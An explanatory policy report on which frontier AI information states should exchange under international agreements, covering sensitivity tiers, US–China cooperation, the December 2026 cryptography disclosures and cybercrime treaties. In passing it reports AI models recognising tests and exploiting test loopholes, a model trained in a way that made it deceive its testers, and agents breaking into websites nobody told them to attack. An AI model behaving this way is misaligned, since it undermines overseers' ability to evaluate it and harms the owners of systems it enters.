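# What frontier AI information states should share under international agreements

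## What states know about frontier AI and why they exchange it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model can write text and code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, so it can carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. Governments have started to tell each other what these systems can do, who misuses them and when they fail. An agreement to share this information has to settle what each state shares, with whom and on what conditions.

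Frontier AI is awkward to define in a legal text because the most advanced models keep changing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with Chinese and foreign contributors, defines it by capability alone, with no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. A numerical threshold would be easier to apply, but it dates quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that some existing rules use training compute to decide which models carry extra duties. Developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, and a training threshold does not account for that gain.

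### Models and the tests governments run on them

A model of this kind is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are numbers that record the strengths of the connections between them. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes on a very large body of data. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model, so many companies keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. Others publish the weights, and their models are called open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where no one monitors them. A government that learns of a danger in an open-weight model therefore cannot count on the developer to switch the model off.

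An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions. On another set of similar questions, the score could plausibly fall anywhere from 74 to 89, so a rival model that scores 87 may be no better. A foreign government can do little with the score unless it also has the model's version and settings, the test method and the margin of error. Even a complete and honest report can mislead, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result.

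Several governments have set up AI institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. The UK has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) describes CAISI as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models. Both institutes had "Safety" in their names until 2025, and older documents use their old names.

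Much of what an institute learns is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both protection and attack. A model that writes working code, for example, can also help someone write malware. To find out whether a model could help build a weapon, testers have to coax it into helping, and Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that a leaked account of how they did so could help a criminal do the same. She adds that research that makes a model safer also makes it more reliable, and therefore more useful to a competitor. The label "safety information" is therefore a poor guide to whether a state can safely share something.

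### Who holds the information

Companies hold most of the information about frontier AI. They know what data they used for training, which safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues write that much of this never leaves the company. Leading developers also have internal systems more capable than their public products, so outsiders who test those products are studying an earlier stage of the technology. Outsiders can't easily build a comparable model to study either, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developers are concentrated in the US and China, which produced 64.5% and 24.2%, respectively, of the 2024 models that the research group Epoch AI classes as notable for their performance, influence, use or cost.

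A few governments see part of what the companies know, through voluntary testing or legal powers. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reports that the UK and US institutes began partly as places to test models that developers submitted voluntarily. Eight major developers agreed to this at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, but the UK institute later had trouble getting access. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators have the legal power to inspect training data, algorithms and pre-launch risks when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. The Chinese rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory during development. Governments also produce their own information, such as test results, testing methods and intelligence about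 foreign laboratories and criminals.

Most states hold little information about frontier AI. The World Internet Conference assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks by the end of August 2026, and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation than in institutions and organization. Fewer than 30% of them, so seven at most, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information, which would miss secret work, and the 24 countries are not a random sample. A state with no testing body and no reporting line has to rely on what a company or another government tells it. It may still have useful information to share, because a fraud or a system failure on its territory leaves evidence there that the developer's home government may never otherwise see.

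### Why states exchange it

The most obvious reason for states to exchange information about frontier AI is that its harms cross borders. A model trained in one country serves users in many others, and a fault in a widely used model can affect every application that depends on it. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The operator of such a portal can see that someone has broken in, but the records that would explain why are likely held by a company abroad, under another government's jurisdiction.

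If rival governments don't tell each other about AI accidents, one may mistake an accident for a deliberate attack and respond to it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says that if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. LaRoche is describing a possibility, and there is little evidence for the wider worry. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a conflict ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). The main argument for a warning channel is that it would be a small burden compared with the mistake it might prevent.

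Testing capacity is also scarce. Thurnherr describes it as limited even at the UK and US institutes, which have the most. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French institute has published advice on what to test first when time, computing power, access and expertise are short. Governments can test more by pooling the work. For example, a model's safeguards sometimes fail when a user writes in a language that is rare in the training data, and few institutes could check dozens of languages alone. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a joint exercise in which Singapore, Japan and the UK led a group of institutes and government offices, including Kenya's and South Korea's, in testing how well models follow safety rules in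 different languages. But if every institute relies on the same test, an error in it misleads them all, so Thurnherr thinks some duplication is worth keeping.

### Why states hold back

Each additional recipient is another place from which information can leak, and the damage varies greatly with what gets out. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model itself. Thurnherr warns that a detailed report of a break-in at an AI company may show other attackers how to get in, and that test results may lead a competitor to a line of research it had not thought promising. Test questions can lose their value even if nobody who reads them is malicious, because public questions may end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. The Canadian institute therefore advises evaluators to keep a large part of their test sets private.

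A state that shares information may also give up a commercial or military advantage. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two months earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, a charge that China called groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Some former American officials think safety talks benefit Washington by giving it valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Beijing can also see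 that such talks would reveal this information, so each side has reason to share only what it expects the other to match.

An institute that depends on voluntary access also needs developers to trust it with their secrets. If a developer finds that a foreign government has received test results for one of its unreleased models, it can stop cooperating. The institute then knows less about domestic models and has less to exchange. Thurnherr expects this risk to shrink if governments gain the power to compel disclosure. By that reasoning, China's regulators should face less of this risk than the British or American institutes do.

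The benefits and risks of sharing depend a good deal on the partner. Allies gain most from pooling tests, and their main risks are leaks and angering companies. Rivals have less reason to pool tests and more to lose by revealing what they know, yet they are also the most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

### Forms of agreement

A bilateral agreement has two parties, while a multilateral agreement has three or more and is usually open to others on common terms. The number of parties affects how much a state can safely disclose. Thurnherr would keep the test results of unreleased models out of a network of institutes, but she leaves room for sharing sensitive items with particular trusted allies. Other information, such as a common definition of an AI incident, becomes more useful as more states use it. But broad agreements also involve long negotiations among governments with different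 priorities and leave each government less freedom to adapt its rules to its own conditions, according to Bengio and colleagues.

States also choose whether an agreement is legally binding, and either kind can have any number of parties. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law, and many governments need domestic approval to join. A memorandum of understanding is a written arrangement between governments that usually creates no legal duty. Ministers can sign one quickly and revise it as the technology changes, but a partner can abandon it just as easily. Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*), while the UK and Canada set out their partnership in a ministerial statement (ISED, *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*). Some understandings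 are unwritten. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times on the planned US–China channel for AI incidents, wants to know whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end of the channel. Even a binding treaty would secure very little information if it left both points open.

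### The position in December 2026

The main arrangements are young. The US and China agreed in September to hold a US–China AI Dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up the incident channel, and their leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Nine countries and the European Union, the US and UK among them, compare testing methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The World AI Cooperation Organization has its headquarters in Shanghai and counts China, Russia and Indonesia among its founding members, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The UK has bilateral arrangements with the US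 and with Canada. Anyone who drafts a further agreement, or sets the scope of one of these, has to answer five questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones:

1. What kinds of information are there, and what would it cost to disclose each?
2. Which facts about criminal misuse, civil capabilities and serious incidents should a state hand over, in what detail and how soon?
3. How will the government obtain those facts, often from private companies, and how can the recipient check them?
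4. Does a bargain with one partner secure more disclosure than an agreement among many?
5. Which clauses will hold the parties to what they have promised and protect what they receive?

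## Sorting information by what its disclosure would cost

A state can release more information later, but it can't take back what a foreign government has already read. Before the state shares an item, someone has to judge what harm it could do in the wrong hands. Two papers from 2025 help with this. Thurnherr wrote one, on what the British and American AI institutes should tell friendly institutes, and co-wrote the other, on research that rivals could do together.

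### Thurnherr's two questions

Thurnherr wrote soon after governments had set up an international network of AI institutes. She first asks whether sharing an item would build trust, help the institutes get more done or bring their views closer together. If the institutes agree on how to test models, for example, a developer doesn't have to satisfy different demands in each country and has less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. The institutes need not share an item with none of these benefits, since even finding it and preparing it for a partner takes staff time.

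If the item would do some good, she asks two questions about the risk:

1. Does it include sensitive or proprietary information, such as a company's intellectual property?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research into more capable AI or increase risks to national security?

The answer to each question can be yes, no or unclear. If both answers are no, the institute shares the item by default. If either answer is a clear yes, the institute keeps the item out of the network, at least for now. It decides the remaining cases one by one, according to its own country's priorities. Thurnherr calls these tiers "No Brainers", "High Trust" and the "Gray Area", respectively.

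The definition of an AI incident belongs in the "No Brainer" tier. Institutes have to settle how much damage counts and what it means for an AI system to "cause" it, and they can discuss this without revealing anything about a particular model. The tier also includes standards for evaluations and for estimating risks, lessons about building up an institute, and testing software such as the UK institute's Inspect platform. Governments can share a method for estimating a risk and still decide for themselves how much of that risk to accept.

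The "Gray Area" contains test results for released models, unfinished safety research, forecasts of what future models will do, and detailed evaluation methods. A forecast that the next models will help with a certain kind of attack gives other governments time to prepare, but it may also give criminals a reason to steal such a model.

"High Trust" information includes reports of break-ins at AI companies, test results for unreleased models and access to those models. It also includes weights, datasets, algorithms and detailed knowledge of how a developer built its model, which developers guard most closely. Thurnherr would keep all of this from the network but says sharing some of it with particular trusted allies may be useful.

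Her answers are judgments made without data on how often shared information leaks or how companies react when it does, and she calls the framework provisional. The framework also has no step for weighing benefit against risk, so an item that gets a clear yes stays out of the network however useful it would be there.

### What rivals could work on together

Thurnherr's network consists of governments on fairly good terms. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, take the harder case, with the US and China as their main example. They weigh four risks:

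- Joint work could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help one rival catch up with the other.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. A joint study of AI-assisted hacking, for instance, might require detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a partner the chance to do damage, such as by hiding a way into shared software.

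They apply these to four areas of research and consider two of them, protocols and verification, easier for rivals to work on together. Protocols are written procedures and standards, and verification means methods for checking claims about an AI system. A protocol mostly records what the rivals already know, so writing one together reveals little. States and companies have often tried to turn international standards to their own advantage, though, so rivals could still misuse the process. Verification research is fairly safe because a method for confirming how much computing power a training run used is unlikely to help anyone train a better model. But an inspector who visits a data center to apply the method may also see how the owner protects the site.

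Bucknall and colleagues consider shared infrastructure and evaluations harder, though they don't advise rivals to avoid them. Computers that run large safety experiments can also train a harmful model. General testing software such as Inspect is an exception, since both they and Thurnherr consider it unlikely to expose secrets. The risk of sharing evaluations depends largely on what they test. Two rivals can compare tests for false or biased answers without revealing much, but a test of hacking ability may draw on knowledge that both keep secret.

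An official who wants to share safety research with a rival should ask whether the recipient could use it to build a better model. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorized nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues note that this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Some AI safety techniques, however, could also help a rival make its models more capable. For example, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can improve both its behavior and its performance.

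The paper covers the risks of cooperation but not how much each side would gain, so a low-risk area may still be one where rivals have little worth exchanging.

### How detail, timing and recipient change the answer

The same item can belong in different tiers, depending on how much of it a state shares. For example, if a test shows that a model can help a beginner break into a computer, a government can report the result alone, add a description of the task, or supply the exact prompts that got the model to help. Other testers need the prompts to repeat the test, but a criminal could use them as instructions.

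Prompts can also help a developer. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' performance on many tasks. Testers use such techniques to find the upper limit of what a model can do, and some developers have since built this one into their models' standing instructions. Even without any prompts, a well-designed test of a dangerous ability lets someone who wants that ability measure their progress toward it.

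Much research on testing is safer to share than this. For example, institutes can exchange methods for detecting test questions in a model's training data without revealing how to make any model more dangerous. Early trials also suggest that one party can run a test for another in a secure environment that keeps the test data private. A reasonable default for a detailed evaluation method is therefore to share its design and known errors widely, but to give the prompts only to partners who will repeat the test.

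The sensitivity of test results can also change over time. Thurnherr puts results for an unreleased model in her "High Trust" tier but moves them to the "Gray Area" once the model is public, when a leak would do less commercial harm. The release date is a poor dividing line, though, when developers keep their most capable systems for internal use. Results for such a system could stay in the "High Trust" tier for as long as the company holds it back, while other governments have few other ways to learn about it.

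The harm from disclosing information depends most on who receives it. A state can reduce the risk of leaks from an ally through originator control, the rule that a recipient may not pass information on without the supplier's consent. This rule does not help if the state is worried about what the recipient itself will do. A rival that learns of a promising line of research can pursue it without telling anyone, which may speed up a race between the two states.

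Thurnherr expected her framework to need frequent revision, and her assumption that the institutes would hold much of the information worth sharing has become dated. In December 2026, governments used their intelligence and cybersecurity agencies to share the most sensitive AI finding then known to the public. Officials can still use her questions if they apply them to the information itself, whichever agency holds it. An agreement that covered only AI institutes could miss the most important information.

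### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

That finding concerned cryptography, the mathematical methods that scramble data so that only the intended recipient can read it. Online banking and messaging depend on it. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US government adopted to withstand future quantum computers.

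The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how long a head start the government had.

The public first heard on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithms. Operators of classified and military networks got more practical advice the same day. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told them to find and remove several encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken those methods. At least one private company also knew more than the public did. Cloudflare's chief executive said that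 his firm had received a briefing but could not yet give all the details, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*.

On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use. He would not name the algorithms and did not say when the Americans had told him. If his agency could judge the discovery valid, it either had enough detail to check it or trusted the American assessment.

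Other governments seem to have known less. Germany's cybersecurity agency also issued a warning on 3 December, citing recent publications by AI companies and US security agencies, according to Deutschlandfunk's *BSI und US-Behörden raten wegen KI zu besserer Verschlüsselung* (2026). The agency saw no immediate, widespread threat "based on available information". Its president added that she could not reliably rule out a threat to existing methods in the foreseeable future, according to Arab News' *Germany’s cybersecurity agency urges AI-proof encryption upgrades*. A European Union spokesman said that Europe shared the American concerns and assessment, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). Unlike Britain, neither Germany nor the EU said it had received a private briefing, though either may have had one. There is no public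 sign that Washington briefed Beijing.

An official applying Thurnherr's questions to this case first has to split it into parts. The advice to move to post-quantum standards contains no company secrets and gives an attacker little, so it can go to everyone. For the method of attack, the answer to the security question is clearly yes. The answer to the question about company secrets is probably yes too, since the method reveals something about what unreleased models can do. The names of the affected algorithms are harder to place. A capable rival could learn from them where to look, though a name alone is not a working attack. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, so hostile states are the main worry. An ally needs the names to know which systems to replace first, and it can replace them without knowing the method. The names therefore belong in the "High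 Trust" tier, and allies who depend on the affected algorithms should receive them first.

It is hard to release the advice and keep the names secret. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outsiders tried to work out the secret from the guidance. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption. Either the guidance revealed part of what the government meant to withhold, or he is wrong and some organizations may now replace the wrong systems first. Soghoian worries that a panicked upgrade will cost more than a planned one and may knock important services offline.

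Thurnherr's two questions miss those harms because both are about what happens if information leaks. A government that stays ignorant can't properly protect its own banks and ministries. Her framework needs a third question about what the recipient will be unable to protect without the information. Without the December findings, that could be a great deal, which is a strong argument for giving Germany the same information as Britain.

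These weaknesses may not stay secret for long either. Two companies found them separately, so a third could too, and OpenAI and Anthropic point out that American laboratories are not the only ones that could. Both are moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Withholding the names allows time for that work, but it makes less sense as more systems become safe or if a foreign laboratory reaches the same result. A state that withholds such an item should set a date to review the decision.

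Anthropic had published other AI research on cryptography on 30 November, describing a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind the new standards. Matishak and Martin report that the company showed the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them for others to scrutinize. According to Soghoian, outside experts found the work interesting but saw no threat to cryptography in use. Anthropic's unpublished finding, by contrast, affected systems that people rely on today.

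The person who decides which tier an item belongs in may have an interest in the answer. For example, an agency that breaks foreign codes can lose a source of intelligence when everyone fixes a weakness. The US has a procedure for weighing secrecy against public safety when the government finds a security flaw. Soghoian thinks this procedure favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions.

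### What to leave out altogether

Thurnherr's top tier does not rule out a state giving even model weights to a trusted ally. There is a good case for a stricter rule in information-sharing agreements, one that excludes weights, training secrets and military systems whoever the partner is.

A partner can find out what a model can do without having its weights, by reading the test results or running its own tests on the developer's computers. Developers already struggle to protect their own copies. According to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. At that level a company can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state. States can still cooperate on protecting weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest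 common security standards and ways for an outsider to confirm that a company meets them without seeing the weights. Withholding weights serves no purpose for open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

Sharing training secrets, such as a developer's algorithms and datasets, would mostly help the recipient's own industry. But sometimes the training itself creates the danger, and other governments need to know. A state can warn them, without revealing the full training method, that a certain kind of training made a model deceive its testers.

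Few governments would sign an agreement that required them to disclose details of their military systems, because those details reveal plans and weak points. States can still make promises about such systems without describing them. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces also use general-purpose models, so excluding every model with a military user could remove most of frontier AI from the agreement. The exclusion should instead cover what the armed forces do with a model and leave the civil version in the agreement. It should not stop a state from warning another about a dangerous accident.

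With these exclusions, the categories fall into four groups:

| Tier | What belongs there | What would move an item |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Definitions of an AI incident; standards for evaluations and risk estimates; general testing software; lessons on running an institute; advice to replace old encryption | Confidential company details or secret examples move it up |
| Decide case by case | Test results for released models; unfinished safety research; forecasts; detailed evaluation methods | Prompts that draw out dangerous behavior move it up; a summary can move down |
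| Trusted allies only | Test results for unreleased models and access to them; detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies; undisclosed weaknesses in encryption | Release of the model, repair of the weakness or discovery by others moves it down |
| Leave out | Weights that the developer has not published; training secrets; details of military systems | Publication by the owner ends the need for secrecy |

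## Information on criminal misuse

Officials looking for information that rival governments could safely share often start with criminal misuse. This information covers non-state actors, such as gangs, terrorists and lone offenders, who use AI for fraud, hacking, weapons or other crime. A gang that uses a chatbot to write convincing scam messages can defraud people in Shanghai and Chicago on the same day, and neither government gains from it. Because the information is about a third party, sharing it also reveals little about a state's own AI. If the United States told China that scammers had opened fifty accounts with an American AI company, China would learn about the scammers but almost nothing about how advanced the best American models are.

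Chinese experts make a similar case. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) lists AI's help to terrorist organizations among the risks no country can handle alone. Sun hopes work on such risks will lead the Chinese and US governments to see each other as "co-risk bearers", not just competitors.

A report about criminals can still reveal something about its sender, such as how the sender detected them. The sender can limit this by describing what the criminals did but not how it found them.

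### Four items to exchange

The category covers four items, which different people hold and which lose their value at different speeds. No treaty sets the speeds suggested here.

| Item | Who usually holds it first | Who needs it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and infrastructure indicators | AI companies, banks, victims, police | Police and cyber response teams where the offenders or victims are | Within hours |
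| Patterns of misuse | AI companies, police | Other developers, AI institutes, police | Within weeks, or days if the crime is still going on |
| Assessments of how much AI helps an offender | AI institutes, developers | Governments and developers that set safeguards | Within months, or at once if the danger is grave |
| Requests for evidence | The investigators who make them | Authorities in the country where the records are | Hours to preserve the records; handing them over takes longer |

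An indicator is a detail that lets others recognize an offender's activity, such as an account name, an internet address or a bank account. Offenders can change these within a day, so a warning that passes through two foreign ministries may arrive too late. AI companies can also collect indicators only from offenders who have accounts with them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with the developer, so victims and police hold most of the traces. A country whose companies publish their weights may therefore have fewer indicators to offer than one whose companies run their models themselves, even if both are equally willing to share.

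Patterns of misuse last longer. They include the kinds of crime people attempt with AI, how they spread the work over many accounts and what they do when a model refuses. Other developers can use these patterns to look for the same behavior in their own systems without knowing anyone's name. As with test results, a description is enough for most recipients, and exact prompts should go only to people who can fix the weakness.

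An assessment of how much AI helps an offender compares what the same person could do with and without a model. A model that writes a good scam email helps a practiced fraudster little, but it may help someone who doesn't speak the victim's language a lot. These assessments reveal more about a country's models than the other items do. A government can share the conclusion that AI has made a certain crime easier, and handle the underlying tests under its rules for capability data.

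When investigators ask a foreign government for records to use as evidence, they tell it whom they suspect. The request is sensitive because a corrupt official can warn the suspect. It also carries the most legal weight, because the records may end up in court.

### What American and Chinese experts recommend

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have run unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. In a collection of essays by participants, Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* recommends that the US and China tell each other about people who have tried to misuse AI models. The information would cover the types of activity, examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behavior, what the offenders probably intended, and the individuals or groups who may be responsible. Chan argues that even limited information about particular attempts would help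 agencies and companies in both countries prepare for similar ones, and might reveal a cross-border operation that neither country could see alone.

Chan also proposes common safety guidelines and an emergency channel. The guidelines would make it harder for criminals to switch to whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. The channel would help if a group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other. The two governments have worked together on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before, though Chan concedes that this cooperation was limited.

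In a reply, Qi Haotian, a member of the Chinese delegation, agrees with most of this but sets conditions. He wants the two sides to start with specific dangers, such as AI-assisted break-ins or misuse of biology, and proceed in small steps that don't require agreement on political values. He also wants safeguards that don't hold back poorer countries' use of AI. Qi thinks the danger depends on the setting as well as the model. AI tools for biological design, for example, are most dangerous where laboratories have weak oversight and people can buy materials across borders. An American assessment of how much a model helps may therefore be too low or too high for another country.

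Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese participant, doubts that two states are enough, because criminals can go wherever the rules are loosest. This matters more for some kinds of information than for others. Chan notes that American and Chinese laboratories develop most of the world's top models, so patterns of misuse shared between those two countries could reach most of the people who build safeguards. Indicators and evidence need to be shared among many more states, since a fraud may have victims in Kenya, servers in Germany and organizers in Cambodia.

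The essays are proposals, and neither government has adopted the list. Chan includes suspects on the list but offers no rule for protecting their personal data. This gap matters most when the two governments disagree about who is a criminal.

### The channels that already exist

Police and prosecutors already have a treaty for much of this work, the 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, drew it up, and states outside Europe can join. The Council's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* shows that Seychelles and Kazakhstan have since acceded, with effect from early 2027.

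Article 26 of the convention lets a party send another party information from its own investigations without waiting for a request. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Note #14* (2025) lists what parties have sent, including police intelligence, internet addresses, bank details, software vulnerabilities and the contents of messages. In practice, parties use the article for any crime, so one could use it to warn another about someone who had used AI to plan a poisoning. The sender may attach conditions, commonly that the recipient use the information only for a stated purpose, get consent before passing it to a third country, protect personal data, and send similar information in return when it can. A recipient that accepts the conditions is bound by them. If it can't meet one, it must tell the sender, which then decides whether to go ahead.

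But Article 26 says only that a party "may" share information, so the party that has it decides whether to send it.

For urgent cases, each party must also keep a contact point available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Eurojust's *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2022) explains that the drafters wanted this because an offender can delete evidence from thousands of kilometers away with a few keystrokes. The contact point can have electronic records preserved quickly. Investigators then request the records through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state obtains evidence from another. A later protocol would let investigators ask foreign service providers directly for subscriber data, as Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts second additional protocol on electronic evidence* describes. In June 2026, the convention's committee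 was still urging parties to ratify the protocol, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026).

The contact points are better suited to handling requests for evidence than to assessing AI. By November 2025, 81 parties had at least one. The Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) counts 68 in police forces and 19 in prosecution services, but only three in cybersecurity bodies. A duty officer can arrange for a company to keep a suspect's chat records, but few could judge whether those chats would have helped the suspect make a weapon.

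Crimes covered by the Budapest Convention are still covered when the offender uses AI. A scam is still fraud if a model wrote the messages. In a joint statement about AI-generated material, the Council of Europe and a sister committee pointed out that the convention's ban on child sexual abuse material extends to realistic simulated images. The gaps are in information sharing, because Article 26 covers only information from criminal investigations. If a company blocks a suspicious user and nobody opens an investigation, there may be nothing to send. Most assessments of how much AI helps offenders also fall outside the article, since AI institutes' tests aren't part of a criminal investigation. The convention's committee set up a working group to study whether current criminal law covers offences "against and by means of AI systems", according to the Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial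 intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026). The group's study was due in October 2026.

The other gap is in membership, since the Council of Europe's list of countries in the contact network includes the US, the UK, Japan and Brazil but not China, Russia or India.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The three missing states, China, Russia and India, have all signed a newer treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime. China and Russia signed on the day it opened for signature in October 2025, and India signed in September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The treaty provides for mutual legal assistance and has its own round-the-clock contact network. It requires parties to criminalise eleven offences in their national law, according to the SIRIUS Project's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

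None of this is in operation yet, because the UN Cybercrime Convention does not have the 40 ratifications it needs. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports 96 signatures but only three ratifications as of 4 December. According to the United Nations, the treaty takes effect on the ninetieth day after the fortieth state joins, so March 2027 is the earliest possible date even if 37 more governments ratified at once. It will probably take much longer because national parliaments move slowly.

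The US has not signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime and China has not joined the Budapest Convention, so the two leading AI powers have no cybercrime convention in common. If they want to exchange information on criminal misuse regularly, they need a bilateral arrangement, perhaps through the US–China AI Dialogue.

It is less clear how well the UN treaty fits AI crime. *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI* (Marotta and Madnick, 2025) compares the treaty's articles with more than 70 AI-related incidents from 2023 to 2025. The paper matches break-ins to AI systems with the article on illegal access, and scams that use faked voices or videos with the article on fraud. It concludes that the treaty works better for some kinds of AI crime than for others. Its scoring is hard to rely on because a type of crime earns points toward an "effective" rating for being common or complicated, neither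 of which measures how well the law covers it. The comparison of articles is more useful. For instance, the article on criminal tools applies to devices designed primarily for cybercrime, which includes a tool built to automate break-ins but not a general-purpose model that criminals happen to use.

Marotta and Madnick also point out that the idea of criminal intent is hard to apply to autonomous AI. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack, there may be no offender to report. States still need to know about such a case, but it should be reported as an AI incident.

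### Cyber response teams

Many countries also have a national cyber response team, which helps organizations stop attacks and repair their systems. These teams exchange technical warnings, such as addresses to block and flaws to fix. Because they focus on the attack, they can act before anyone has identified a suspect or proved a crime, so they are often the quickest route for sharing infrastructure indicators. Britain learned of the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 through a similar link between national cyber agencies.

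Their work is mostly limited to computer security, though. If someone uses a chatbot to seek help with a toxin, or a cloned voice to extort money from a family, no computer network needs repair and the team may never hear of it. Developers see more of this misuse, and some exchange threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An agreement on AI misuse should name a contact who can pass such cases to the right police force or health agency.

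### When states define crime differently

The strongest objection to sharing this information is that one government may treat as a criminal someone whom another considers a journalist. Several governments want to add offences to the UN Cybercrime Convention through a protocol, before anyone has seen the treaty work. China's proposal would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and offences about historical content, as well as any other intentional unlawful act that causes substantial harm through computer systems. Under rules like these, a government could ask an AI company's home state for the records of someone who used a chatbot to write a leaflet about a massacre.

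The EU wants any new offences to be clearly defined and specific to computers. Britain would first ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other treaties leave a gap. Norway and New Zealand have also urged restraint. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention avoids naming particular technologies, so existing offences can already apply to crimes committed with AI.

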